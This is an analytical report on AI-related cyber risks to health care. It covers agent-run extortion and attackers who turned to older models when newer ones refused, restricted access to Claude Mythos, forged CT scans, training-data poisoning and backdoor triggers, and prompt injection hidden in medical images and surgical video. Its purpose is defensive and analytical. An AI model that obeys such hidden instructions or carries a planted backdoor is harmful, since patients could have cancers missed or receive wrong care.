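Nobody has published a count of AI-run attacks on health care. Reported ransomware attacks on the sector nearly doubled in 2025, but no evidence links that rise to agents. In *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026), security executive Simon Phillips complained of "too much hype around AI capabilities" that leaves organisations struggling to understand the effect on their own systems. His complaint is fair for health care, where the best-documented agent-run extortion campaign is still the one from August 2025.

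### What account bans and detection achieve

GTG-2002 exploited a coding agent's ability to work out an unfamiliar system and write programs to act on it. The same ability makes these agents useful to hospital software teams and security testers. Fagerland found a considerable number of apparently legitimate security tests on the exposed Cairn panels, alongside criminal activity. An AI developer therefore has to judge who is asking and why, often from little more than the user's own word. GTG-2002 and the attacker in Mexico both claimed to be authorised testers.

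Anthropic banned GTG-2002's accounts, started building a classifier for this type of activity and passed technical details to partners so that they could look for the same attacker. A ban cuts off a criminal's access to the model until they find another way in, and investigators can use the logs to see what the attacker was doing. But this ban came after the criminal had attacked at least 17 organisations.

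Blocking requests as they arrive can prevent harm rather than stop it partway. Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's most capable models now block requests for help with tasks such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Security professionals who need help with riskier work can apply to a verification programme, but small organisations may find it harder to qualify, as with the programme for biologists.

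There is some evidence that blocking works. The September operator turned to an older Claude model after newer ones refused, and none of the break-ins in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. However, the older model and the open-source models used with it were enough to break into 27 companies in six days, so the refusals reduced the operator's capability somewhat but didn't stop the campaign. Curtis Simpson of Gambit told Reuters that the contest between AI providers and such users would be "a cat-and-mouse game" (Claims Journal, 2026).

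Some attackers use AI models through stolen access keys instead of their own accounts. ShinyHunters affiliates took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the paying customer it belongs to, who is billed for them. If the developer cancels the key, that customer loses service until a new one is in place. Even a short interruption would affect clinicians if the customer supplies note-taking software to hospitals.

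These controls do not apply to a model that runs on the attacker's own machines. Some developers publish their trained models as files that anyone with suitable computers can run. The user has no account that could be closed, no company sees the requests, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The user can also remove safeguards or train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

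The 2026 campaigns had not gone that far. The September operator's agent programs were open source, but the models behind them, including some from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, ran through a paid cloud service called OpenRouter, which could in principle have closed the account. The operator may have rented access because private hardware for a large model is expensive. That cost will become less of an obstacle as smaller models improve.

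An attacker with a private model still has to reach victims over the internet, so defenders have other ways to disrupt the attack. Gambit warned many of the affected companies and worked with partners to take down the September operator's servers. Hospitals can make theft harder and less profitable whichever model the criminal uses. AEPD recommended the familiar measures of fixing known flaws, limiting access, controlling suppliers and holding less personal data. Holding less data is the hardest of these for a hospital, because a doctor may need a patient's scan from ten years ago. A supplier that only transcribes consultations has no such reason to keep the recordings.

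## Claude Mythos and restricted access to models that find software flaws

Spain's data protection agency advised organisations to fix known software flaws, but a hospital can only fix a flaw that somebody has found. In early 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public and chose restricted access, which means offering a capable model, or a less filtered version of it, only to vetted users.

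Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, explained the decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maintainers do not know about. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance.

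TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* described a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. The attack would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

### Who could use the model

Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, NVIDIA, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

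Hospitals complained that they had been left out of the partner list. Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, noted that "healthcare appears absent from the partner list" in *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review). He asked AI developers to include hospitals and the companies that make their software. Partners had also signed confidentiality agreements, so a hospital could not easily learn what they had found. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Anthropic loosened the agreements in May, after a member of Congress asked it to reconsider them. The company said the partners had originally wanted confidentiality.

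In June the project grew from about 50 organisations to about 200, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) listed health care among the industries represented by the roughly 150 new members. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A health care supplier can serve that many patients, as the attack on Change Healthcare showed, though no single hospital does.

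Epic, whose electronic health record many American hospitals use, is one of the members. Its chief security officer, Stirling Martin, confirmed this to customers in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM*. Martin said AI models found things in Epic's code that its own experts could not see, and linked separate weaknesses into a single route of attack. Hospitals should expect more urgent security fixes than usual.

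Most hospitals would benefit more if their suppliers had access to Mythos than if they had it themselves. A hospital rarely has the source code of its record system or scanners, so it could not repair most of the flaws the model found in them. It could use the model to look for mistakes in its own network setup, but few small hospitals have the staff to do that. Edathumparampil's complaint is therefore strongest for the makers of medical software, who got access about two months after the big technology companies.

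### The three access tiers of October

Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block hacking. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the next step, in August, when it let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and return only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic chose this arrangement because it considered the danger greatest when someone can prompt the model directly. A list of flaws would also help an attacker, which is presumably why the service is meant for code the customer owns.

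On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its verification programme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
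| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, including writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised simulated attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The US government helps to review applications for the Specialized tier. Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain banned in every tier.

Regional hospitals can now apply for access, as Becker's Hospital Review pointed out, and the Defense tier should suit most of them. An applicant must confirm that its staff use a second proof of identity when they log in and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will also need phishing-resistant login. These requirements are modest, but some health organisations may not meet them, as Change Healthcare would not have in 2024.

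The Red Team tier is much harder for a hospital to enter. An in-house team needs proof of its testers' skill and evidence of its employer's security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays people who report flaws. A 24-bed hospital would normally hire a testing firm instead, which must apply for itself and then get a second approval before it can use Claude on clients' systems.

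Taking part also creates a privacy risk for hospitals. Anthropic keeps data from users in the programme to look for misuse, unless they have an exemption. A hospital's security logs can contain patients' names, so its staff would have to remove the names first or accept that Anthropic holds a copy.

OpenAI was more open at first. It released GPT-5.5 generally in April and used a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to make security work easier for vetted users. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised version in May. OpenAI still forbids trusted users to steal data, create malicious software or test systems without permission. It offered $10 million in credits, a tenth of Anthropic's commitment. By October the two companies had much the same arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and fewer restrictions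 for vetted users.

OpenAI has also started a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat warnings among thousands of American public organisations, including public hospitals. The pilot combines model access with training and hands-on help. Its initial participants come from the public sector and water systems, so few hospitals may benefit at first. However, that kind of support would suit a small hospital better than access to a powerful model alone.

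### How a flaw leads to a fix or an attack

When a model finds a possible flaw, a defender still has several steps to go through:

1. Someone reproduces the problem to confirm that it is real and that an intruder could reach it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maintainer, meaning the company or volunteers who look after the software.
3. The maintainer writes a fix, tests it and releases it.
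4. Every organisation that uses the software installs the fix.

An attacker who finds the same flaw also has to confirm that it is real, then write an exploit and look for a system that has the flaw. The attacker does not need to persuade a maintainer or wait for a release, and a false alarm wastes only some computing time. AI shortens the search for both sides, but the attacker has fewer slow steps left afterward.

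Publishing a fix is dangerous for a hospital that updates slowly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. A hospital that has not installed the fix is then easier to attack than when nobody knew about the flaw. Finding more flaws therefore makes hospitals safer only if they can install more fixes.

### Reports are outrunning repairs

By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 projects, most of them without this outside review. Maintainers had released fixes for 629.

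VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that maintainers had been told about another 4,866 flaws with no recorded fix. By this count, about 4% of the reported flaws have been fixed, compared with 12% by Anthropic's count.

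Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two figures and found that they agree but measure different things. The 629 are all the flaws for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. Only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, and it undermines VulnCheck's point that fixes have stalled. VulnCheck saw the number marked fixed rise by only 15 between September and November, from 202 to 217. But the same VulnCheck researcher recorded Anthropic's own total as 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so that total rose by 208 in about two months.

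Maintainers are still falling behind because Anthropic sent them more than 2,700 new reports over the same two months. In late May, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. Since then, the share of flaws with a fix has roughly doubled, but the number of unfixed flaws has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

These totals leave out the flaws that partners find and fix in their own products. Anthropic said in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Hospitals run a lot of commercial software, so the uncounted fixes may matter more to them than those in the totals. Nobody outside the companies can check how many uncounted fixes there were.

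Many of the reports are also less serious than they first appear. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of them by early November. Of those, it had rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and nine were still awaiting assessment. Anthropic's finding that 94% of reviewed flaws were real covers only those that outside firms had checked, so the curl results do not contradict it. When Anthropic sends a report without review, the software's maintainers have to check it themselves.

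In September, Garrity compared the severity ratings in the ledger. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The outside firms agreed with Claude in 88% of cases, though Anthropic engages them. Anthropic explains that maintainers apply rules specific to their own projects. Inflated ratings make it harder for a hospital with two security staff to find the few fixes that cannot wait.

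Attackers use roughly 1.4% of all recorded software flaws, according to VulnCheck. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that this share had stayed about the same while the total number of flaws more than doubled. At that rate, attackers would use about 1,300 of the 93,450 flaws VulnCheck had counted for the year by early November.

VulnCheck traced 442 recorded flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. At the general rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. It could equally mean that the project is working, since a flaw is less useful to criminals if the maintainer fixes it before they know of it. The numbers are too small to firmly support either explanation. The general rate may also rise, because writing an exploit has always taken skilled work, and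 models like Mythos can now do much of that work.

AI could also help repair flaws, but its fixes need careful checking. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* reports a test in which ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to fix six serious and complex flaws. Few of the fixes closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw, and others subtly changed the program, which in an infusion pump could alter a patient's dose. The researchers chose hard cases and both companies have since released stronger models, so the results for routine flaws today are probably better.

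### A flaw in public health software

The clearest case of a repaired flaw in health software is in DHIS2, a free system developed at the University of Oslo. Health ministries in many low- and middle-income countries use it to collect and analyse health data. Anthropic credits the flaw's discovery to "Claude" without naming the model, so it may not have been Mythos.

The flaw would have let someone with an ordinary account read data that the account should not have had access to. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-55084 Detail*, the official US record, confirms that an attacker had to be logged in, which made the flaw less dangerous than one that anyone on the internet could exploit. But a health ministry may give accounts to staff in hundreds of clinics, and attackers often have stolen passwords.

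According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-FW0V6SAJ* (2026), Claude found the flaw on 16 April, and an outside firm checked it and reported it to the developers on 7 May. The developers released a fix 32 days later, on 8 June. Anthropic published the details on 17 August, which gave users ten weeks to install the fix first. Because DHIS2 is open source, a determined attacker could have studied the changed code from the day the fix was released.

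DHIS2 also released the fix for versions 2.37 to 2.39, which it no longer supports, but it did not run its usual tests for new faults on these releases. Users had to be on the last regular release of a version before installing the fix, so a ministry that had fallen behind had to update twice. Nobody has published how many ministries did so.

### Why hospitals install fixes slowly

Hospital software is hard to switch off because emergency departments need their records even at night, when an office could restart its computers. Edathumparampil said that health records and similar products have longer upgrade cycles because clinical systems must keep running. UNC Health, in North Carolina, has begun to warn clinical teams that maintenance may come at shorter notice, and Jefferson Health, in Philadelphia, wants staff to accept same-day updates.

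Medical devices take even longer to update. A scanner or patient monitor may run an ordinary operating system, but the hospital usually cannot update it as it would a laptop. The device's maker has to check that the update does not interfere with the machine's medical functions and then approve or supply it. Someone then has to take each device out of use, install the update and check that it works. A hospital with several hundred infusion pumps has to do this between patients, and staff may first need to locate the pumps.

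For old systems that no longer get fixes, Glynn Stanton, chief information officer of Yale New Haven Health, recommended dividing up the hospital's network so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot reach the others. This also takes skilled staff, and hospitals are short of them.

Old software is common enough in hospitals that suppliers have made special arrangements for it. Shortly before Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, the American Hospital Association announced that the company would give rural hospitals free extended security updates (AHA, 2025). The updates help hospitals that cannot afford to replace their computers, but they only postpone the cost.

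Jason Elrod, the security chief of MultiCare Health System, said in Digital Health Insights' *What could Claude Mythos mean for healthcare cyber risks?* (2026), "I cannot make all my vulnerable systems invulnerable." Elrod aims to make flaws harder to exploit and to limit how far an intruder can get. This approach is sensible for any hospital because it also works against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

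### Health-ISAC's forecast

Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (12 May 2026), written with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, warned that Mythos lets non-experts carry out complex attacks. It predicted that AI tools that find software flaws and lack safeguards would spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026, through unrestricted releases or open-source models, and that Chinese companies would match Mythos within six to 12 months.

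Health-ISAC compared the danger to that of Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to simulate break-ins. Criminals have abused it since its release in 2012, including against health care organisations. In 2023, more than a decade later, Microsoft, Health-ISAC and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, took action against the abuse and seized internet domains that criminals were using.

The comparison with Cobalt Strike fits open models better than Mythos. A criminal with a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike can run it without its owner's involvement. Mythos runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can close an account or block a request. The comparison would fit better if someone stole the model or gained access through a partner's account. Health-ISAC noted existing claims of unauthorised access to Mythos. According to Digital Health Insights, TechCrunch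 had reported that a group said it had got in, though without malicious intent.

Seven months later, the forecast looks partly right. Attack tools that need little supervision spread during 2026, as the September campaign against online retailers showed, but Anthropic has reported no break-ins that used its strongest models. Judging by the public evidence, the tools that spread are a cheaper way to use weaker models.

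The prediction about Chinese companies cannot be settled until May 2027. In June, Anthropic similarly estimated that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The best open models, most of them Chinese, generally trail the best closed ones by some months. Mythos Preview is already eight months old, so the gap between it and the models anyone can download may now be small or gone. Known attacks are a poor guide to whether the gap has closed, because the most careful attackers are the least likely to appear in public reports.

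### Whether restriction was worth it

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, both sides would have begun searching on the same day, and attackers would have needed fewer steps to use a flaw than defenders needed to fix it. Instead, Microsoft, Google and Apple could begin fixing the operating systems and browsers that almost every hospital uses. Small hospitals get those fixes without needing access to the model.

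However, restricting access gives a few companies a great deal of power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that access to models gives security firms a competitive advantage, alongside talent and data. A small firm that specialises in hospitals might do better work for them than a large one, yet lose clients because it did not get the best model first. The October tiers reduce this problem by letting small testing firms apply, but Anthropic still sets the conditions and can withdraw access at its discretion.

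Another weakness is the risk of leaks, which rises as the programme grows. About 50 organisations had access in April and about 200 in June, and since October there has been no fixed number. Each one has employees and passwords that an attacker could target. Keeping the group small would limit that risk but exclude more hospitals and the companies that serve them. Anthropic's rules on logins and access keys are a reasonable compromise, because they protect the model and push applicants towards measures they should take anyway.

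The head start also ends when comparable models become available without safeguards, and Anthropic can restrict only its own model. In the six months between the launch of Glasswing and the opening of the three tiers, DHIS2's developers had time to fix their flaw and Epic had time to search its code, but hospitals need years to replace their old systems.

On balance, withholding the model in April was justified. Even a few months matter when a flaw affects every major operating system, and the main drawback for legitimate users was a delay. Anthropic could have done better by including medical software makers from the start, since its own announcement said that attacks on hospitals put lives at risk.

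Anthropic also put most of its support into finding flaws and writing fixes. In October, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that experts still saw repair as the main bottleneck. The $100 million Anthropic promised in April and the $35 million fund for open-source projects it added in August are both credits for using Claude, and its $4 million in donations went to open-source groups. Credits can help a maintainer write a fix, but they do not pay for a technician to take 300 infusion pumps out of use one at a time and update them.

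## Tampering with scans, training data and inputs of medical AI

Until a hospital installs a fix for a security flaw, an intruder who knows about it can lock or copy files, or change them while everything keeps running. An attacker might change a scan before anyone reads it, the data a medical AI model learns from, or the inputs to a trained model. Changing a scan usually takes access to the hospital's network. Planting bad training data may take only an ordinary job at a clinic that contributes data, and an instruction to the model can arrive hidden in a file that a patient brings from another clinic.

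### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues built an image generator that could add fake lung tumours to CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) and erase real ones. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. Thirty scans had an added tumour, 30 had their tumours removed and 20 were untouched, 10 of which showed cancer. The researchers then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to find the fakes among 20 more scans.

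| | Radiologists not warned | Radiologists warned |
|---|---|---|
| Added tumour diagnosed as cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Patient with removed tumour judged healthy | 94% | 87% |

The 94% figure is closer to 90% in the paper's detailed counts. The figures for warned radiologists are rough because each comes from only 15 readings. On the untouched scans in the first round, the radiologists found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and never diagnosed it in a healthy patient, so the tampering clearly caused the errors.

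The radiologists judged that a third of the tumours added to scans called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. A biopsy would probably show no cancer, but the patient would already have had the procedure. Removing a tumour from a scan is more dangerous because a clear scan prompts no further tests, so the mistake could go unnoticed until the cancer causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan.

A lung-screening program that had won a $1 million competition did no better. It diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans from which tumours had been removed. A hospital that used such a program as a second reader would therefore have had little protection against this tampering.

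The quality of the generator mattered. When the researchers used a simpler program to paste ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified every fake. Generators that draw realistic tissue also have medical uses, such as producing teaching images or extra examples of rare diseases for training a classifier.

### Forgeries from general image models

In 2019 the researchers had to train their own generator on hundreds of lung scans. General-purpose image models can now make similar forgeries from a plain-language description. *MedForge* (2026) used ten of them to make 63,286 forged medical images, about half with a lesion added and half with one removed.

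Radiologists often fail to notice fake scans. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them fake. Only 41% of the radiologists who did not know the study's purpose noticed AI-generated images. Once warned, they told real from fake correctly 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy did not depend on experience.

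The forgeries in that study were complete X-rays of people who do not exist. An attacker who wants to mislead a particular patient's doctor has to keep that patient's anatomy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, using image models from OpenAI and Google to add a disease to a real, healthy chest X-ray. Four radiologists looking for fakes caught 34% of these, compared with 56% of X-rays the models made from text alone.

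The radiologists also judged 7.6% of genuine X-rays to be fake. Forgeries are presumably very rare. If one X-ray in 10,000 were forged, readers with these error rates would flag about 760 genuine images in every 10,000 and have about a one-in-three chance of catching the forgery. No radiology department could work that way, so asking radiologists to be suspicious is a poor defence.

Software can look for traces that image generators leave behind. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that beat human experts on a collection covering six types of medical image. However, detectors tend to learn traces particular to the generators they were trained on. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites accuracy of 99.82% on fake skin images but notes that such scores come from controlled datasets. Accuracy could be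 lower on compressed files or images from another hospital's scanner.

In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors trained on forged CT scans from one generator could catch forgeries from others. Their detector beat the alternatives by 9.1 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. They also noted that an earlier method detected added lesions well but struggled with removed ones, because the repaired area looks much like healthy tissue. This resemblance also makes removals hard for people to catch.

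### Signing scans at the machine

A digital signature can reveal that a scan has been altered, however realistic the forgery looks. The scanner uses a secret key to compute a code from the image and stores the code in the file. If anyone changes the image afterwards, the code no longer matches, and the radiologist's software can show a warning.

The standard file format for medical images can hold digital signatures. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital imaging system use them, although some suppliers offered the feature. RSNA listed signatures among its recommended solutions in 2026, so they are probably still not routine. Mirsky and colleagues and RSNA both based their recommendations on how signatures work, and neither reported a hospital trial.

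Digital signatures would protect scans sent outside the hospital, such as the mammograms in England's EDITH trial. They cannot help if an intruder alters the image before the scanner signs it, steals the signing key, or attacks a hospital whose viewing software does not check signatures. They also cannot authenticate older, unsigned scans. Signing would interfere little with care, but hospitals would depend on suppliers to update scanners, which is slow.

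Encrypting scans as they cross the hospital network would also make tampering harder. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans during a covert test in a working hospital. The supplier of the hospital's imaging system, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that hospitals using the system did not use encryption because "it is not common practice". Another option is an invisible watermark that tampering disturbs, but it adds noise to the image and could interfere with diagnosis.

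### Misinformation in training text

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the open internet. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on that text. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works, the researchers planted AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular collection of training text. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

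Corrupting 0.001% of a language model's training data significantly raised the risk that it would give harmful medical answers. The most popular open tests of medical language models did not detect the corruption, so a hospital comparing products by their test scores would not have noticed it.

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, was enough to insert false medical claims. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false statements, and the model still performed normally on other medical tasks. Hospitals that download free models should therefore confirm that the file is the one its developer released, which a signature on the file would allow them to do.

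Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Because it checks the answers, it works with any model and could also catch ordinary mistakes. But it might wrongly flag a true statement about a new treatment until someone updates the database.

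### Why a larger dataset gives little protection

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of different sizes to test whether more good data dilutes the bad. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor because the model acts normally until the phrase appears.

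The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixth of the share that Alber and colleagues used.

Drawing on 41 security studies, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are typically enough to compromise a medical AI system, whatever the size of the dataset, and that such attacks usually succeed at least 60% of the time.

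Suppose someone plants 250 doctored images in the training data of a scan-reading program, and the developer checks 100 images at random.

| Training images | Share that is poisoned | Chance that the check includes a poisoned image |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 2.5% |

If the attack's effect depended on the share of doctored images, the attacker would need 25,000 in the largest dataset to match the effect of 250 in the smallest. If it depends on their number, 250 are enough for all three datasets, and the size of the largest mainly makes them harder to find. Even the 92% figure is optimistic, because the person checking has to recognise a doctored image on sight, and the radiologists in Mirsky's study mostly could not.

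The number of poisoned images can matter more than their share of the training data. A program typically goes through its data three to five times, so it processes the 250 poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times in total, however many clean images the data contains. Few or none of the clean images contain the trigger, so they don't train the program to ignore it.

This explanation fits backdoors better than general misinformation. A false claim about a common drug has to compete with many correct statements about the same drug, so more accurate text probably does help against misinformation. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They tested general-purpose models much smaller than today's largest, and many of the image studies that Abtahi relied on used everyday pictures instead of scans. The fixed number is a good reason not to rely on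 a dataset's size for protection, but the evidence is too limited to treat 250 as a precise threshold for medical AI.

### Slow detection, tracked sources and disagreeing models

Abtahi estimates that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and longer if many institutions share the data. This is an expert's judgement, since no one has timed a real case. In 6 to 12 months, a programme that reads 1,000 scans a week would read 26,000 to 52,000 scans. A poisoned AI might miss disease mainly in one group of patients, which would look like the inequalities that already exist in health care.

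Privacy law could add to the delay. Comparing patients across hospitals is the best way to spot an odd pattern, but Abtahi notes that most institutions avoid large-scale checks of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules, even though American and European law leaves some room for security monitoring. Federated learning has a similar drawback. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which keeps records private but also prevents hospitals from inspecting each other's data.

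Recording where each training image came from makes an attack easier to undo. In one of Abtahi's examples, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 images each, and one hospital's images include all 250 poisoned ones. With a record of sources, a developer who finds one poisoned image can search 20,000 images instead of a million, then retrain without that hospital's data. The record does not make the first poisoned image easier to find. Keeping it adds some paperwork for the hospitals but does not make the data less precise or withhold it from researchers.

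Abtahi also proposes running several models from different makers, or older and newer versions of one model, and sending cases to a person when they disagree. An attacker who had poisoned one model would then have to poison the others too. Because some disagreement is normal, Abtahi suggests watching for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. Expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5% of cases. If the models disagreed as often, a programme reading 1,000 scans a week would have 30 to 50 cases for people to review even without an attack, and radiologists are already scarce.

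The proposal has no measured effect yet, and Abtahi, who describes it as theoretical, has not assessed its costs or rate of false alarms. It would also fail if the different products all started from the same poisoned model. In Abtahi's supply-chain scenario, one compromised developer affects 50 to 200 institutions at once, and a hospital that builds its own model still faces this risk if it starts from someone else's.

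### Hidden instructions in images and video

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them. It needs no access to the model or its training data. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested it on general models that can interpret both pictures and text, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT scans, ultrasound and photographs of skin. In 594 attacks, an added instruction told the model to describe the organ as healthy. Some versions were hard for a person to notice.

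| Model | Cancers missed normally | Cancers missed with a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models missed so many cancers without any attack that no hospital should have used them for diagnosis. They are also more than two years old now, and the study included only 18 patients. It is still good evidence that a hidden instruction can keep a model from reporting what it would otherwise detect, because each model did much worse on the same images when the instruction was added.

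Later models have the same weakness. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. A misleading message on screen throughout the clip cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust of the four, from 80% to 50%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. Messages that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

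The attack made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that was not there. A surgeon watching the operation would probably notice either mistake. The danger is greater for tasks people might hand over to the software, such as counting sponges. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests that newer models are more resistant, but the study tested no models released in 2026.

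Prompt injection exploits these models' ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. The program in Sweden's MASAI trial takes no written instructions, so nobody could attack it this way. A general model cannot prevent such attacks by ignoring all text in an image, because labels and measurements on a scan matter for diagnosis.

Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences, separately and together. One told the model to behave ethically, and the other had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Neither defence, nor the two combined, helped three of the four models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%, which is still far too high for cancer diagnosis. The second copy probably failed because it had the same weakness as the first, which supports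 Abtahi's case for using models that differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step helped one and made another worse.

Web pages and clinical notes can also contain hidden instructions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers this risk often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that look up documents or act as agents. It recommends checking where documents come from and isolating the tool to limit the damage if the model follows a hidden instruction. However, a tool that cannot open other systems is less useful to a doctor.

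### Who would gain from tampering

None of these teams reports a confirmed attack on a real patient. Mirsky, Alber, Clusmann, Zhang and their colleagues all ran experiments, and Abtahi's eight scenarios are hypothetical. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi told an interviewer that the paper did not suggest poisoning was already happening in health care. The lack of confirmed attacks is less reassuring than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked, because successful tampering would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis and few hospitals would check for it.

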